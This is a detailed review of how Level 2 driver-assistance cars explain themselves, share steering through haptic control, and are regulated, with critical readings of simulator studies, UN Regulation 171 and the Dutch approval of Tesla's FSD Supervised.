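Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 110 km/h on a clear motorway. Just before a bridge, it brakes hard for two seconds because its software has mistaken the bridge's shadow for a stationary vehicle, and a van hits it from behind. An engineer, an accident investigator and the driver would each need a different explanation of what happened.

The engineer has to find the fault and repair it:

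> The camera network classified a shadow 70 metres ahead as a stationary vehicle, with a score of 0.72, above the braking threshold of 0.70. When we edit the shadow out of the recorded images, the car does not brake.

The last sentence matters most because it reports a test of the cause, not just a suggested cause. The engineer can now collect other images of shadows and check whether a new version of the software still brakes for them.

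The investigator has to establish who could have prevented the collision:

> The automation had been on for 22 minutes when it braked from 110 to 82 km/h in two seconds without an alert. The driver pressed the accelerator 1.8 seconds after braking began. Before releasing this software, the manufacturer had received 40 reports of unexplained braking at bridges.

The network's score is less important to an investigator than the times, the alerts and what the manufacturer knew, which are available only if the car kept a record. Omeiza and Kunze quote a British recommendation that automated vehicles should store key data from before, during and after an accident for use in investigations.

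The driver has less than two seconds. The car cannot tell her that it is braking for a shadow, because software that had recognised the shadow would not have braked. The best it can do is report its mistaken reason immediately:

> "Vehicle ahead."

If the car also draws a box around the supposed vehicle, the driver can see that the box contains only bare road and press the accelerator. Without the box, she might reasonably suspect that the car has detected something she can't see. The message "Slowing for your safety" would sound more reassuring, but it wouldn't help her tell a real obstacle from an imaginary one, because it fits both.

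A second explanation after the trip could help the driver: "This car sometimes brakes for shadows under bridges. Check behind you as you approach one, and be ready to press the accelerator." She would also need to know that pressing the accelerator may stop the car from braking for a real obstacle.

### Trust without calibration

Several of these experiments treat higher trust as a benefit, but an explanation can raise trust without making it better matched to the car's abilities. Suppose a driver's trust in her car is 70 out of 100 on motorways, where it works well, and 60 in towns, where it often fails. If friendly explanations raise both figures by 15 points, she trusts the car more everywhere but is no better at telling where she can rely on it, and she is probably worse off in towns.

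Wang and colleagues' results show why this is a concern. Drivers who saw the green line rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than drivers without a display, and those who saw both the line and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher. They reported more trust even though the car had just failed to handle a hazard and the display had exposed its failures.

Charitably, drivers may have been rating the display together with the automation, since a car that shows its mistakes is easier to supervise than one that hides them. Researchers could test this by comparing trust after successes and failures, then checking whether drivers with the display rely on the car more when it is working and less when it isn't. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* suggests that its interface may have calibrated trust, but the interface could have produced the same higher ratings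 by merely reassuring drivers.

A driver who takes over at every unfamiliar symbol will avoid some silent failures, but she will also brake when there is no hazard and may cause rear-end collisions. Experiments should therefore count unnecessary takeovers as well as successful ones.

### Explanations that are fluent and false

An explanation can also give a reason that had nothing to do with what the car did. Suppose the car brakes for a shadow while a cyclist is riding along a side road. A separate language model that turns camera images into sentences might produce "Slowing for cyclist". The driver sees the cyclist, accepts the explanation and lets the car brake. She doesn't realize that the car made a mistake, even though she checked the explanation against the road as she should.

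Omeiza and Kunze distinguish an explanation's usefulness to people from its faithfulness to how the system works. Researchers usually test usefulness with user studies and faithfulness with measurements, such as checking whether the system's behaviour changes when the input does. Researchers in automated driving have mostly relied on user studies. Such studies would probably give "Slowing for cyclist" a good score, even though removing the cyclist from the images would show that the car brakes anyway.

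Language models make the problem more pressing because they can produce a plausible sentence about almost any scene. Rakotonirainy and colleagues propose using them at Levels 3 to 5 to adapt explanations to the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation. *How LLM-Awareness and Explanation Format Shape Driver Experience During AV Anomalies* (2025) examines whether drivers' experience depends on the explanation's format and on knowing that a language model is involved. Drivers could greatly prefer such explanations without supervising any better, which is a particular concern at Level 2, where they may have to act on a false one. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) studies the related question of how errors in explanations affect people's comfort, reliance and confidence.

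When a driver is supervising the car during the drive, a box around a detected object is less likely than a generated sentence to present an invented reason, provided the box comes directly from the data that the planning software uses. But the box shows only that the car detected the object, not that the object caused the car to brake.

### Can explanations close a responsibility gap?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI alone cannot close responsibility gaps. They point out that an explanation may reach only specialists or come too late, and that opaque algorithms are just one cause of the gaps. Explaining the algorithm does not remove the other causes that Santoni de Sio and colleagues list, which include the number of people involved, the shift of public functions to private actors, and engineers' ignorance of their new duties.

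The Key Largo crash supports them. Even if Tesla had explained perfectly why emergency braking did not respond to the Tahoe, Autopilot would still have worked on a road it was not intended for, and Tesla would still have let a driver with 23 strikeouts continue much as before.

One argument for better explanations is that they directly address two of the four gaps, those in moral and public accountability, which consist largely of people being unable to explain what a system did. Without the car's data, the court in the Key Largo case could hardly have established that the car had detected the Tahoe.

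A defender of explanations could add that they can give drivers the understanding that tracing requires. A short demonstration before McGee's first drive might have corrected his belief that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. This defence concerns explanations that drivers can use, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci were criticising reliance on explainable algorithms. They could accept the defence, since they object to treating explanations as the only remedy.

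Explanations that arrive too late are harder to defend. If a car displays "Vehicle not recognised" one second before a crash, its manufacturer can argue in court that the driver knew about the problem, much as Tesla cited the alerts that McGee had received. The message would then make the driver more of a moral crumple zone, because she would take more of the blame for a crash she had little time to prevent.

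Before anyone treats such a message as evidence that a driver was at fault, they should find out how many ordinary drivers avoid the crash when given the same message at the same moment. A simulator experiment could measure this if it included enough drivers and they weren't expecting a failure.

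## Signalling the car's intention through the steering wheel

A driver with her hands on the wheel can feel the car begin to steer, without waiting to hear a spoken message or looking at a display that may draw her eyes from the road. Haptic (touch-based) shared control makes use of this by having the driver and the automation steer at the same time, each responding to the other's force. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time, and authority switches between them.

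George and colleagues compared the two in a driving simulator at Delft, where 24 people supervised a car that repeatedly steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers reacted sooner with shared control and tended to feel more in control. But the experiment also gives reasons to doubt that drivers' feeling of control reflects how much control they have.

### Two ways to divide the steering

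Both modes used the same simple program, which steered the car along a path the researchers had recorded in advance. With shared control, the program and the driver both applied torque (turning force, measured in newton metres) to the wheel. If the program turns the wheel left with 1 newton metre and the driver turns it right with 1.5, then, ignoring other forces, the wheel moves right, but the driver feels the program resisting her throughout. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* describes the wheel in such a system as the interface of a communication loop. The driver feels the force at the wheel, while the automation measures the angle their combined torque produces.

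With traded control, the program stopped steering completely as soon as the driver's torque passed 0.2 newton metres. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is about 1 newton at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. Once her torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the program gradually resumed steering. At 50 km/h, a driver who swerved around the motorcyclist and then relaxed her arms travelled only about 14 metres before the car began steering back towards its own path.

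George and colleagues deliberately kept both modes basic. The traded version had no sounds or takeover requests, and the shared version did not adapt its path to the driver. A commercial system of either kind might do better, so the results compare only two particular controllers.

### Overtaking past a motorcyclist

The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. Each wore a virtual-reality headset, held a force-feedback steering wheel and drove the same 1.4 kilometres of rural road nine times. The car kept to 50 km/h and participants had no pedals, so they could avoid a collision only by steering. Nine vehicles ahead were travelling at 40 km/h, and five more were coming the other way. Participants had to pull out into the oncoming lane repeatedly to overtake the slower vehicles.

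The drivers made the first trip manually. The other eight trips came in random order, four with shared control and four with traded control. At some point in each of these eight, the program's path crossed a motorcyclist's, as if the car had failed to detect him. A second motorcyclist was never in danger, and the researchers varied the positions of both so that drivers could not learn where the failure would happen.

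However, drivers could easily learn to expect a failure. The researchers had told them that the system was still in development, could cause collisions and needed them to intervene. It then failed in every automated drive, each under two minutes long. On the Volvo test track, the car had driven almost perfectly for half an hour before drivers met the obstacle. The Delft experiment therefore tests how people correct a car they have good reason to distrust. It can't show whether shared control would keep them alert after months of uneventful driving.

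### Turning the four properties into questions

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. George and colleagues derived five of them from the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for meaningful human control.

| What the driver rated | Property behind it |
|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the car | Ability and authority to control it |
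| The car understood my intentions | Shared representations |
| I understood the car's behaviour | Shared representations |
| The car and I were working towards the same goal | Shared representations |
| I felt responsible for the driving task | A link to a human aware of being responsible |
| I felt safe | None (added because it may colour the other ratings) |
| I trusted the car | None (added for the same reason) |

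Three statements came from shared representations, because understanding between driver and car has to be mutual and lead to cooperation. None came from the moral operational design domain, which was the same in both modes and so could not explain a difference between them.

A single questionnaire statement can't cover a whole property of meaningful human control. A driver's ability to control the car depends on her workload and her awareness of the traffic, and the questionnaire covered neither. The statement on responsibility covers whether she felt responsible during the drive, but not whether anyone could trace responsibility to her afterwards. George and colleagues accepted these gaps to keep the questionnaire short enough to repeat eight times.

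### What the drivers did

The researchers predicted eight differences in behaviour between the modes and found four of them. The table gives the size of those four in standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread around their average.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure began | Shorter | Confirmed | 1.33 |
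| Highest torque the driver applied | Lower | Confirmed | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Confirmed | 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | More | Confirmed | 1.37 |
| Conflict between the two torques | Less | No clear difference | – |
| Steering reversals | Fewer | No clear difference | – |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | Less | No clear difference | – |
| Deviation from the program's path | More | No clear difference | – |

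The two largest differences are hard to interpret because the researchers had to define reactions and takeovers differently for each mode. With traded control, a reaction or takeover meant that the driver had pushed hard enough to disengage the program. With shared control, it meant that her torque had begun to oppose the program's. A driver holding the wheel firmly may oppose an unexpected turn by keeping her arms still, before she has noticed the motorcyclist. Her resistance could still save him, but it would not show that shared control had made her more vigilant.

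Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it had the same definition in both modes. It is the time until the car and the motorcyclist would touch if neither changed speed or direction, so a longer time leaves more room for error. It is also the least certain of the four confirmed results. Its p-value was 0.03, which rises to 0.24 when multiplied by eight, a simple correction for the eight comparisons. The difference in peak torque is more certain. Drivers did not have to push as hard with shared control, which matters if they would otherwise struggle with the wheel beside a motorcyclist.

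### What went with feeling understood

George and colleagues made another 15 predictions about how behaviour would relate to the ratings, and the data confirmed only one: the more the driver and the program steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood her.

To measure conflict, the researchers multiplied the two torques whenever they pointed in opposite directions and exceeded 0.2 newton metres, then averaged the result over the drive. The slope relating conflict to the rating was −0.34, so the model predicted a rating 0.34 lower for a drive with one standard deviation more conflict than another in the same mode. That drop is modest whether it is in points on the 10-point scale or in standard deviations of the rating. If conflict and the rating were unrelated, a slope this steep would occur by chance about one time in 1,000 (p = 0.001).

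If none of the 15 predicted relationships existed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 54% probability of at least one p-value below 0.05. The p-value for conflict is still below 0.05 when multiplied by 15 to correct for the number of tests, since 15 times 0.001 is 0.015. The other 14 predictions failed, but this is limited evidence against them, because an experiment with 24 people can easily miss a real but moderate relationship.

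In one of those failures, the researchers had expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but those who reacted slowly did (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). This result was no longer significant after the correction, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it is a problem for anyone who wants to measure control by asking drivers about it.

Complacency is one possible explanation, because a driver who feels in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers with shared control both rated their control higher and reacted faster. But complacency remains plausible. Their model already accounts for the mode, so the slope reflects differences between drives in the same mode. Drivers could react faster on average with shared control and still react slowest on the drives in which they felt most in control.

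George and colleagues also suggest that the size of the correction affects how much in control a driver feels. A driver who reacts early may need to move the wheel only slightly and hardly feel that she has done anything, while one who reacts late has to swerve and afterwards remembers having saved the situation. If so, drivers who react early would feel less in control than those who react late, even though they have more time and more options.

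### What helped and what got in the way

Drivers rated shared control higher for sufficient control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. But George and colleagues had not predicted these differences and call the analysis exploratory. They also explored links between the seven ratings and nine measures of behaviour, first for both modes together and then for each separately. This gives up to 189 slopes. If nothing were related, about nine would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and they did not correct for this. They also describe one of the slopes as positive but print it as negative. The exploratory results are best treated as ideas to test in the next experiment.

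The drivers' written comments help explain why the wheel mattered so much. Two said that gentle torque helped them understand what the car was about to do. For them, the torque was almost a usable explanation, because they felt it as the manoeuvre began and did not have to look away from the road. Others complained that the torque was too strong or that the wheel jerked needlessly. Torque can therefore inform or annoy drivers, depending largely on its strength.

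Drivers also felt more in control when they always had access to the wheel and could easily override the car. They felt less in control when the wheel pushed against their will, which happened in both modes. Four drivers mentioned the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover, a problem linked to traded control. One driver felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too early and nearly caused a crash.

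Participants rated their sense of responsibility fairly high under both shared and traded control, and the ratings did not differ significantly. One participant described their role as supervisor under traded control and driver under shared control. Under shared control, a participant felt less responsible when the car forced a movement, and under traded control, another felt less responsible when they had no physical part in the steering. One driver felt more responsible because they distrusted the car.

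Many of these comments come from only one or two people, and sorting them took judgement. Two researchers independently checked 57 factors and at first agreed on 38 (67%), then settled the rest by discussion and ended up with 47.

### Feeling understood by a car that understood nobody

The program had no information about what any driver intended. It followed a recorded path with the same fixed settings for every driver, and in every automated drive the path led towards a motorcyclist. Even so, drivers' ratings of how well the car understood them varied with the amount of conflict at the wheel. George and colleagues acknowledge that the car "never truly 'understands'" the driver, and conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding through careful tuning, without making the car more intelligent or adaptive.

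Tuning can change how a car feels. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* reports a simulator experiment that varied how strongly the automation helped with upcoming curves. With more support, conflict between the torques fell by 70% and steering effort by 81%, and drivers accepted the system more readily. These are improvements when the automation is following a good path. But this tuning would not make the car better at detecting motorcyclists, though a driver who found it pleasant and cooperative might expect it to.

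Low conflict is also a poor target on its own. Suppose the car steers towards the motorcyclist on two drives. On the first, the driver fights the wheel for two seconds and misses him. On the second, she lets the car steer and hits him. The second drive has less conflict, and if she hadn't seen the motorcyclist, she might have felt that the car understood her perfectly until the collision. Designers should therefore measure conflict separately in ordinary driving, where less is better, and during failures, where the driver has to oppose the car and they should measure how easily she can override it.

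Meaningful human control requires more than feeling in control. The program alone failed completely at tracking, since it would have steered the same way whether or not a motorcyclist was there. The gap a driver left beside the motorcyclist is the evidence that she made up for this. Her rating of the car afterwards adds little, particularly if a late swerve makes her feel more in control than a small, early correction does.

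Asking drivers whether they feel responsible has a similar weakness. George and colleagues observe that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even though the system's faults may have made it harder for them to act on that responsibility. A manufacturer could get good scores on that question by reminding drivers at the start of each trip that they are responsible.

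Ratings are still useful because a driver who feels that the car is resisting her steering may switch it off or hesitate to correct it next time, and an assessor couldn't tell why from the car's data alone. An assessor could compare ratings with the results of staged failures to find designs that do well on one but poorly on the other, the worst being a car that drivers rate highly but fail to correct.

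Some newer designs respond to more than a recorded path. *Adaptive Haptic Shared Control for Vehicle Steering* describes a controller that adjusts its support to match how the driver steers as visibility changes. The controller in *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* corrects the steering to avoid oncoming vehicles, pushing harder as the risk rises. It also tells the driver about its limits and when to take control and overtake. The first controller responds to the driver's behaviour, and the second to a reason she almost certainly has, which is to avoid a collision. Both are closer to tracking than a car that merely feels agreeable, provided their sensors have detected what matters.

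### Cooperative steering in cars on sale

Some production cars already share the steering to a degree. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) call a Level 2 system cooperative if its lane centring stays on while the driver steers within the lane. They surveyed 1,260 American owners between August 2023 and March 2024. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems in the survey were cooperative, while the Tesla and General Motors systems switched lane centring off when the driver steered.

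Owners watched videos of their make of car overtaking a pickup with a loaded trailer and said what they would do. When the pickup drove along the line between the lanes, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would have no hands on the wheel. When the pickup first swerved in and out of its lane, they were 48% less likely. The two groups did not differ significantly on an empty stretch of road.

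IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* quotes the lead researcher calling the differences sizable. They are large in relative terms, but few owners of any make said they would go hands-free beside the pickup. In the more dangerous video, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners and 5% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would. The owners were also responding to a video, not driving. And because they had chosen their cars, cooperative steering may not be what made the Ford and Nissan owners more cautious.

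The survey's most worrying result was that a majority of owners of every make thought their lane centring stayed on while they steered, including those whose cars switched it off. When a GM driver moves to the left side of her lane to give a lorry more room, the car stops centring itself and does not start again until she has returned to the middle. If she believes that she is still sharing control with the car and relaxes her grip, neither of them is steering.

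Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to hesitate. Only 13% to 18% of owners, depending on the make, said they preferred to be involved in the steering, while roughly two-thirds to three-quarters preferred to leave it to the system. But owners who thought the car kept supporting them when they steered liked its response more. Drivers may accept shared control more readily if it feels like help rather than an obligation.

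### What shared control costs

The main argument for sharing control is that it helps drivers when the automation fails. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road. Evidence from ordinary driving is more mixed. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of haptic cues in automated cars, describes an earlier lane-change experiment in which shared control improved lane keeping and drivers felt comfortable and in control. But they had to apply more torque at the start of the manoeuvre, when the car was still guiding them along the old lane.

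That extra effort is hard to avoid, because a car cannot always detect when its driver is about to change lanes. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems resist so strongly that drivers complain the car is "fighting" them. Some manufacturers make overriding easier by reducing the resistance as the driver keeps turning the wheel. But if the guidance is weak, a driver who is already steering as the system would may feel no force at all, and the wheel then feels much as it would with the system off. She still needs a light or a sound to show which mode she is in.

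Drivers may also respond to the added safety by driving faster. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, people drove at 113 km/h on average with haptic steering guidance and at 106 km/h without it. Reducing the guidance at high speeds prevented the increase. The test-track drivers who crashed with their hands on the wheel show that holding it doesn't guarantee attention.

A harder objection is that a driver who shares the steering can spoil a correct manoeuvre. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this in 2020 with automated steering that swerved to avoid a pedestrian. For a hypothetical system that steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, their results imply about 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the driver cannot interfere, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. For emergencies that the car detects and handles this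 reliably, it seems better to leave the driver out of the steering. This doesn't apply to silent failures, when the driver needs to be able to override the automated steering.

Tests in real vehicles are beginning to combine the approaches. *Evaluating Shared Control in Real-World Conditions* (2026) describes a car that switches between power steering, shared control and full automation based on what a driver-monitoring system detects, and signals each change through haptic feedback. The system intervenes only when the car is about to leave a safe part of the lane. In the tests, the risk of lane departure was lower and drivers were more attentive, but the improvement can't be credited to the haptic feedback alone because the car also had driver monitoring.

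Even good haptic steering can't signal every failure. In the Delft simulator, the car turned towards the motorcyclist, so the driver could feel the wheel move. A car that drives straight at a stationary vehicle in its lane may not turn the wheel at all, so the driver would feel nothing different from driving on an empty road. The Teslas and Fords in several of the fatal crashes failed by driving straight at stationary vehicles.

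A force in the accelerator pedal might help with that kind of failure. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) tested a pedal whose stiffness depends on the traffic ahead. After eight minutes, the researchers simulated a camera losing track of the vehicle in front by setting the system's gap reading to 1,000 metres. The pedal became easier to press, although the vehicle was still there and should have made it stiffer. Drivers could feel this mismatch with what they saw, which gave them a cue that the system was no longer detecting the vehicle.

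## Interface requirements in research and in regulation

A car's human-machine interface includes its displays, sounds and steering wheel, as well as an accelerator pedal that changes stiffness. *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (Carsten and Martens, 2018) defines the term this broadly and proposes six principles for designing such interfaces. In 2024 a United Nations regulation made some similar requirements a condition of approving Level 2 systems. The Dutch approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 raised the question of how far a regulator may depart from those requirements.

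### Six principles for the driver's interface

Drivers need to understand what the car can do and what it is doing now. Carsten and Martens think the SAE levels are too coarse to help, because a driver wants to know whether the car is steering, whether it will change lanes and whether it can handle a roundabout. Some BMW and Tesla displays of the time showed lane markings in colour when the car had detected them and in grey or white when it had not, so a driver could check detection at a glance. The Volvo S90 and Mercedes E-Class had only a steering wheel symbol that turned from green to grey. If the car made no sound, a driver who was watching the road would notice the change only when the car began to drift.

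An interface should also help drivers calibrate their trust to the system's abilities, even if that means distrusting it. Carsten and Martens criticise a Tesla display that showed the surrounding traffic in detail, including the vehicle in front of the one ahead. They think it reassures drivers, who can spot a danger only by working out what the display is missing. In their view, it would suit Level 3 or 4 better. A good Level 2 interface would help the driver predict whether the car can cope, for example by showing that it has lost the lane markings. Their criticism of the Tesla display may be a little harsh, because one of the owners interviewed in 2022 used it to look for objects the car had missed, though this takes a diligent driver.

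The third principle is to keep the driver's attention at the level the task requires. Carsten and Martens argue that drivers who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel soon take their eyes off the road. In an earlier simulator experiment by Carsten and colleagues, drivers whose car steered and kept its distance watched a video for 43% of their time on the motorway. The researchers had left them free to do other things but had not encouraged them to. A good interface warns intrusively when hands leave the wheel, and then slows the car or withdraws the system for the rest of the drive. The Tesla Model S that Carsten and Martens describe let a driver go hands-free for about three minutes before it displayed a silent text message.

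Carsten and Martens distinguish two kinds of automation surprise. A car may fail to do something the driver expects, such as moving off when the queue does, which is usually just annoying. It may also do something the driver doesn't expect, such as accelerating when she indicates to leave the motorway, which can be dangerous. A good interface gives the driver notice of what is coming, as a satnav does, and the system cannot be switched on where it doesn't work. They believe such a restriction could have prevented the Williston crash. Their example of bad design is a car that changes lanes on command without checking the blind spot, since few drivers would expect it to skip that check.

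Displays can affect both physical and psychological comfort. Carsten and Martens cite a road study in which 25% of people who looked at a low-mounted display for 15 minutes felt some motion sickness, compared with 13% of those who used a head-up display. These figures matter more for passengers, since a Level 2 driver should not look at any display for that long. Carsten and Martens recommend showing the Level 2 driver very little information, preferably on the windscreen. Constant changes on the display would stress her, but showing almost nothing would leave her uncertain.

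Finally, the interface has to be usable. In 2016 Fiat Chrysler recalled more than a million vehicles with an electronic gear selector that looked conventional but moved differently, so drivers thought they had selected Park when they hadn't. A good control for automation requires two deliberate actions to switch it on, so that drivers don't do it by accident, and has the same symbol in every make of car.

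Carsten and Martens conclude that the designs of their time fell short of best practice in many respects and could confuse drivers, partly because every manufacturer had its own symbols and switches. Airline pilots train on each type of aircraft, but a driver can hire a car with an unfamiliar system and drive it without training. Carsten and Martens call for an independent committee to choose the best solutions and make them standards. Their judgements of particular brands are expert opinion, since they reviewed research and inspected displays but did not test whether drivers misread them.

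### Knowing which mode the car is in

A 1986 definition of mode awareness covers only knowing that a system has several modes and which one is active. Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *Who's in charge?* that drivers must also know what each mode can do, because otherwise they can't tell which tasks are still theirs.

One study used a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person does what participants believe the machine is doing. In June 2019, 20 people each drove a modified Volvo XC90 around the San Francisco Bay Area for about 90 minutes during rush hour. They could switch on a Level 2 system whenever they liked. In dense traffic the car also offered what appeared to be Level 4, but a test driver was secretly driving from the back seat. The interface made the difference between the modes fairly obvious. In the Level 4 mode, the steering wheel locked, the instrument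 display changed and the central screen offered apps such as YouTube. Before the drive, the researchers had also explained both modes and the driver's responsibility in each, both aloud and in writing.

Afterwards, only two of the 20 participants correctly felt responsible in the Level 2 mode and not in the Level 4 mode. Most felt responsible in both, which isn't dangerous, because a driver who keeps watching the road in a Level 4 car only loses some of its benefits. The dangerous mistake is to feel relieved of responsibility at Level 2, and Novakazi and colleagues don't report how many participants made it. They write that trust in the steering led participants to feel less responsible, but their table lists only two mentions of reasons for low responsibility at Level 2.

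Feeling responsible is also different from knowing which mode the car is in. Ten participants said they felt responsible in the Level 4 mode because they were sitting in the driver's seat. Some of them may have known that the car was driving and still thought that a driver is responsible for her car.

Many participants overlooked the symbol for holding the wheel, often until a chime sounded. Two mentioned the symbol as a reason for feeling responsible at Level 2, while nine mentioned steering or monitoring. Drivers seem to have learned more about their role from what they were doing than from the symbol. This favours interfaces that keep the driver steering, although some participants felt that the car was competing with them for the wheel and took this as a sign that they could disengage. These findings come from a first drive, and owners may learn the modes with practice.

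### What UN Regulation 171 requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for approving "driver control assistance systems", its term for Level 2. UNECE hosts the agreement under which many countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The regulation's original text came into force on 22 September 2024. A system must always do what it "shall" do, but "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it can't.

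The car must tell the driver whether the system is active or on standby, what manoeuvre is under way, what she needs to do, and which faults and limits the system has detected. It must also announce manoeuvres that it will initiate or that she must confirm, and if possible give at least three seconds' notice of those it initiates. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Driving straight on towards a stationary vehicle is therefore not a manoeuvre, and the car need not announce it, even though drivers on the Volvo test track and in several of the fatal crashes needed that information.

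The rules on limits are also weaker than they first appear. A system "shall aim to" detect its boundaries and must inform the driver of an approaching one with "appropriate lead time", which the main text does not define in seconds. A manufacturer that declares a boundary the system can't detect must satisfy the approval authority that this does not affect safe operation. This rule could in principle have made Tesla justify Autopilot's inability to detect crossing lorries before the Williston crash, but a manufacturer will be tempted to answer that the driver is watching.

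The original regulation is much more precise about inattentive drivers. The table compares the longest times it allows with those Carsten and Martens report for four cars whose drivers had let go of the wheel.

| | First visual warning | First sound | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 7 Series | About 4 s | 25–40 s | Steering switches off at 25–40 s |
| Volvo V90 | 12 s | 17 s | Steering switches off at 22 s |
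| Mercedes E-Class | 30 s | 60 s | Car slows and stops in its lane |
| Tesla Model S | About 3 min | 15 s later | Car brakes after another 15 s; no Autosteer for the rest of the drive |
| Regulation 171 | 5 s, or 10 s if her eyes are on the road | 10 s later (sound or vibration) | Car begins to bring itself to a safe stop after another 10 s |

Besides shortening the times, the regulation requires the car to stop safely if nobody takes hold of the wheel. A system that switches off its steering instead may leave the car with no one steering.

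When a driver looks away, the car must prompt her to look back at the road within 5 seconds, add a sound or vibration 3 seconds later, and tell her to take control within another 5 seconds. It must begin stopping no later than 18 seconds after she looked away, by which time a car at 100 km/h has travelled 500 metres. Manufacturers also need a strategy for repeated short glances, the pattern that Ford's system did not detect in San Antonio. If the car begins such a stop more than once, the driver must not be able to switch the system on again until she restarts the car.

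The drafters acknowledge in the introduction that monitoring cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who watches the obstacle and waits for the car to brake would satisfy all these rules.

The driver can override the system at any time by steering, braking or accelerating. Overriding it by steering must not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five kilograms and about 50 times the force that disengaged the program in the Delft simulator. When she presses the accelerator, the system may remain "active" as long as her input has priority. The regulation's main text requires the car to show the system's status but does not specifically require it to tell her when pressing the accelerator has suspended its braking, though McGee's car did give him such a message.

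Besides the manual, the manufacturer must provide free information in plain language about the driver's responsibilities, the system's limits, its messages and how to override it. It must not describe the system in a way that would mislead customers. The drafters add that regulation cannot guarantee that drivers will read or understand this material, and McGee, for example, had not opened his manual.

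After a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, the manufacturer has to notify the authority if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. It then investigates whether the system was involved. At least once a year it reports totals, such as the distance driven and how often the system switched itself off because it had reached a limit. These reports could reveal a pattern that no single driver would notice, but the regulation's main text does not require anyone to tell drivers about it.

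The original text left the rules on hands-off driving, and most of the rules on manoeuvres the car initiates, to be added later. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* shows that officials were drafting a supplement to a first series of amendments by December 2024. One proposal from April 2026 would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads without prompting the driver to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

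### The Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands after testing it for more than a year and a half. In its statement, RDW stresses that the car "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. She may take her hands off the wheel but must be ready to take it immediately. Sensors monitor her eyes and whether her hands are available. If she is persistently inattentive, the car gives signals and eventually disables the system temporarily.

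Under the original Regulation 171, the car would have to prompt a hands-off driver within 10 seconds to put her hands back on the wheel, even if she never looked away from the road. Accounts differ on the legal basis for RDW's approval of hands-off driving. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) places the approval under Regulation 171, whereas heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* reports that it does not rest on EU-wide regulations. RDW's statement doesn't mention the regulation. According to UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*, RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which exempts new technology that does not comply with existing rules. The first and last accounts could both be partly right if RDW applied Regulation 171 where it could and the exemption to the rest.

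The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, sent RDW a letter six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) objects that the system appears to go beyond even the second series of amendments, which was still forthcoming. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that a committee meeting in private could extend hands-off driving to cities and rural roads across Europe on the basis of one country's approval.

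RDW mainly argues that strict driver monitoring compensates for drivers having their hands off the wheel. In April it claimed that this made FSD Supervised "safer than other driver assistance systems". After a parliamentary debate in June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* claimed only that the system is "at least as safe". RDW describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing. It also reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

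RDW doesn't define a relevant incident. If the term means a serious crash, a system that averaged one every 8 million kilometres would still have a 5% chance of a record this clean. The record is encouraging, but too short to establish much about rare crashes. RDW has sensibly increased the frequency of Tesla's reports from yearly to monthly.

Tesla's published comparison was between cars driven by its own professional engineers and cars driven by ordinary owners, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which relays a Reuters investigation. This flaw matters particularly for supervision, because an engineer who knows the software's weaknesses is about the best supervisor a Level 2 car could have. We can learn little from her results about how well a commuter would supervise the car after six months. Seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters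 that Tesla had also driven too few miles with the system to compare crash rates. RDW replies that it verified Tesla's data and did extensive tests of its own. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because RDW withholds some information as commercially sensitive and Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed, according to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*. The US congressman in that headline had asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works.

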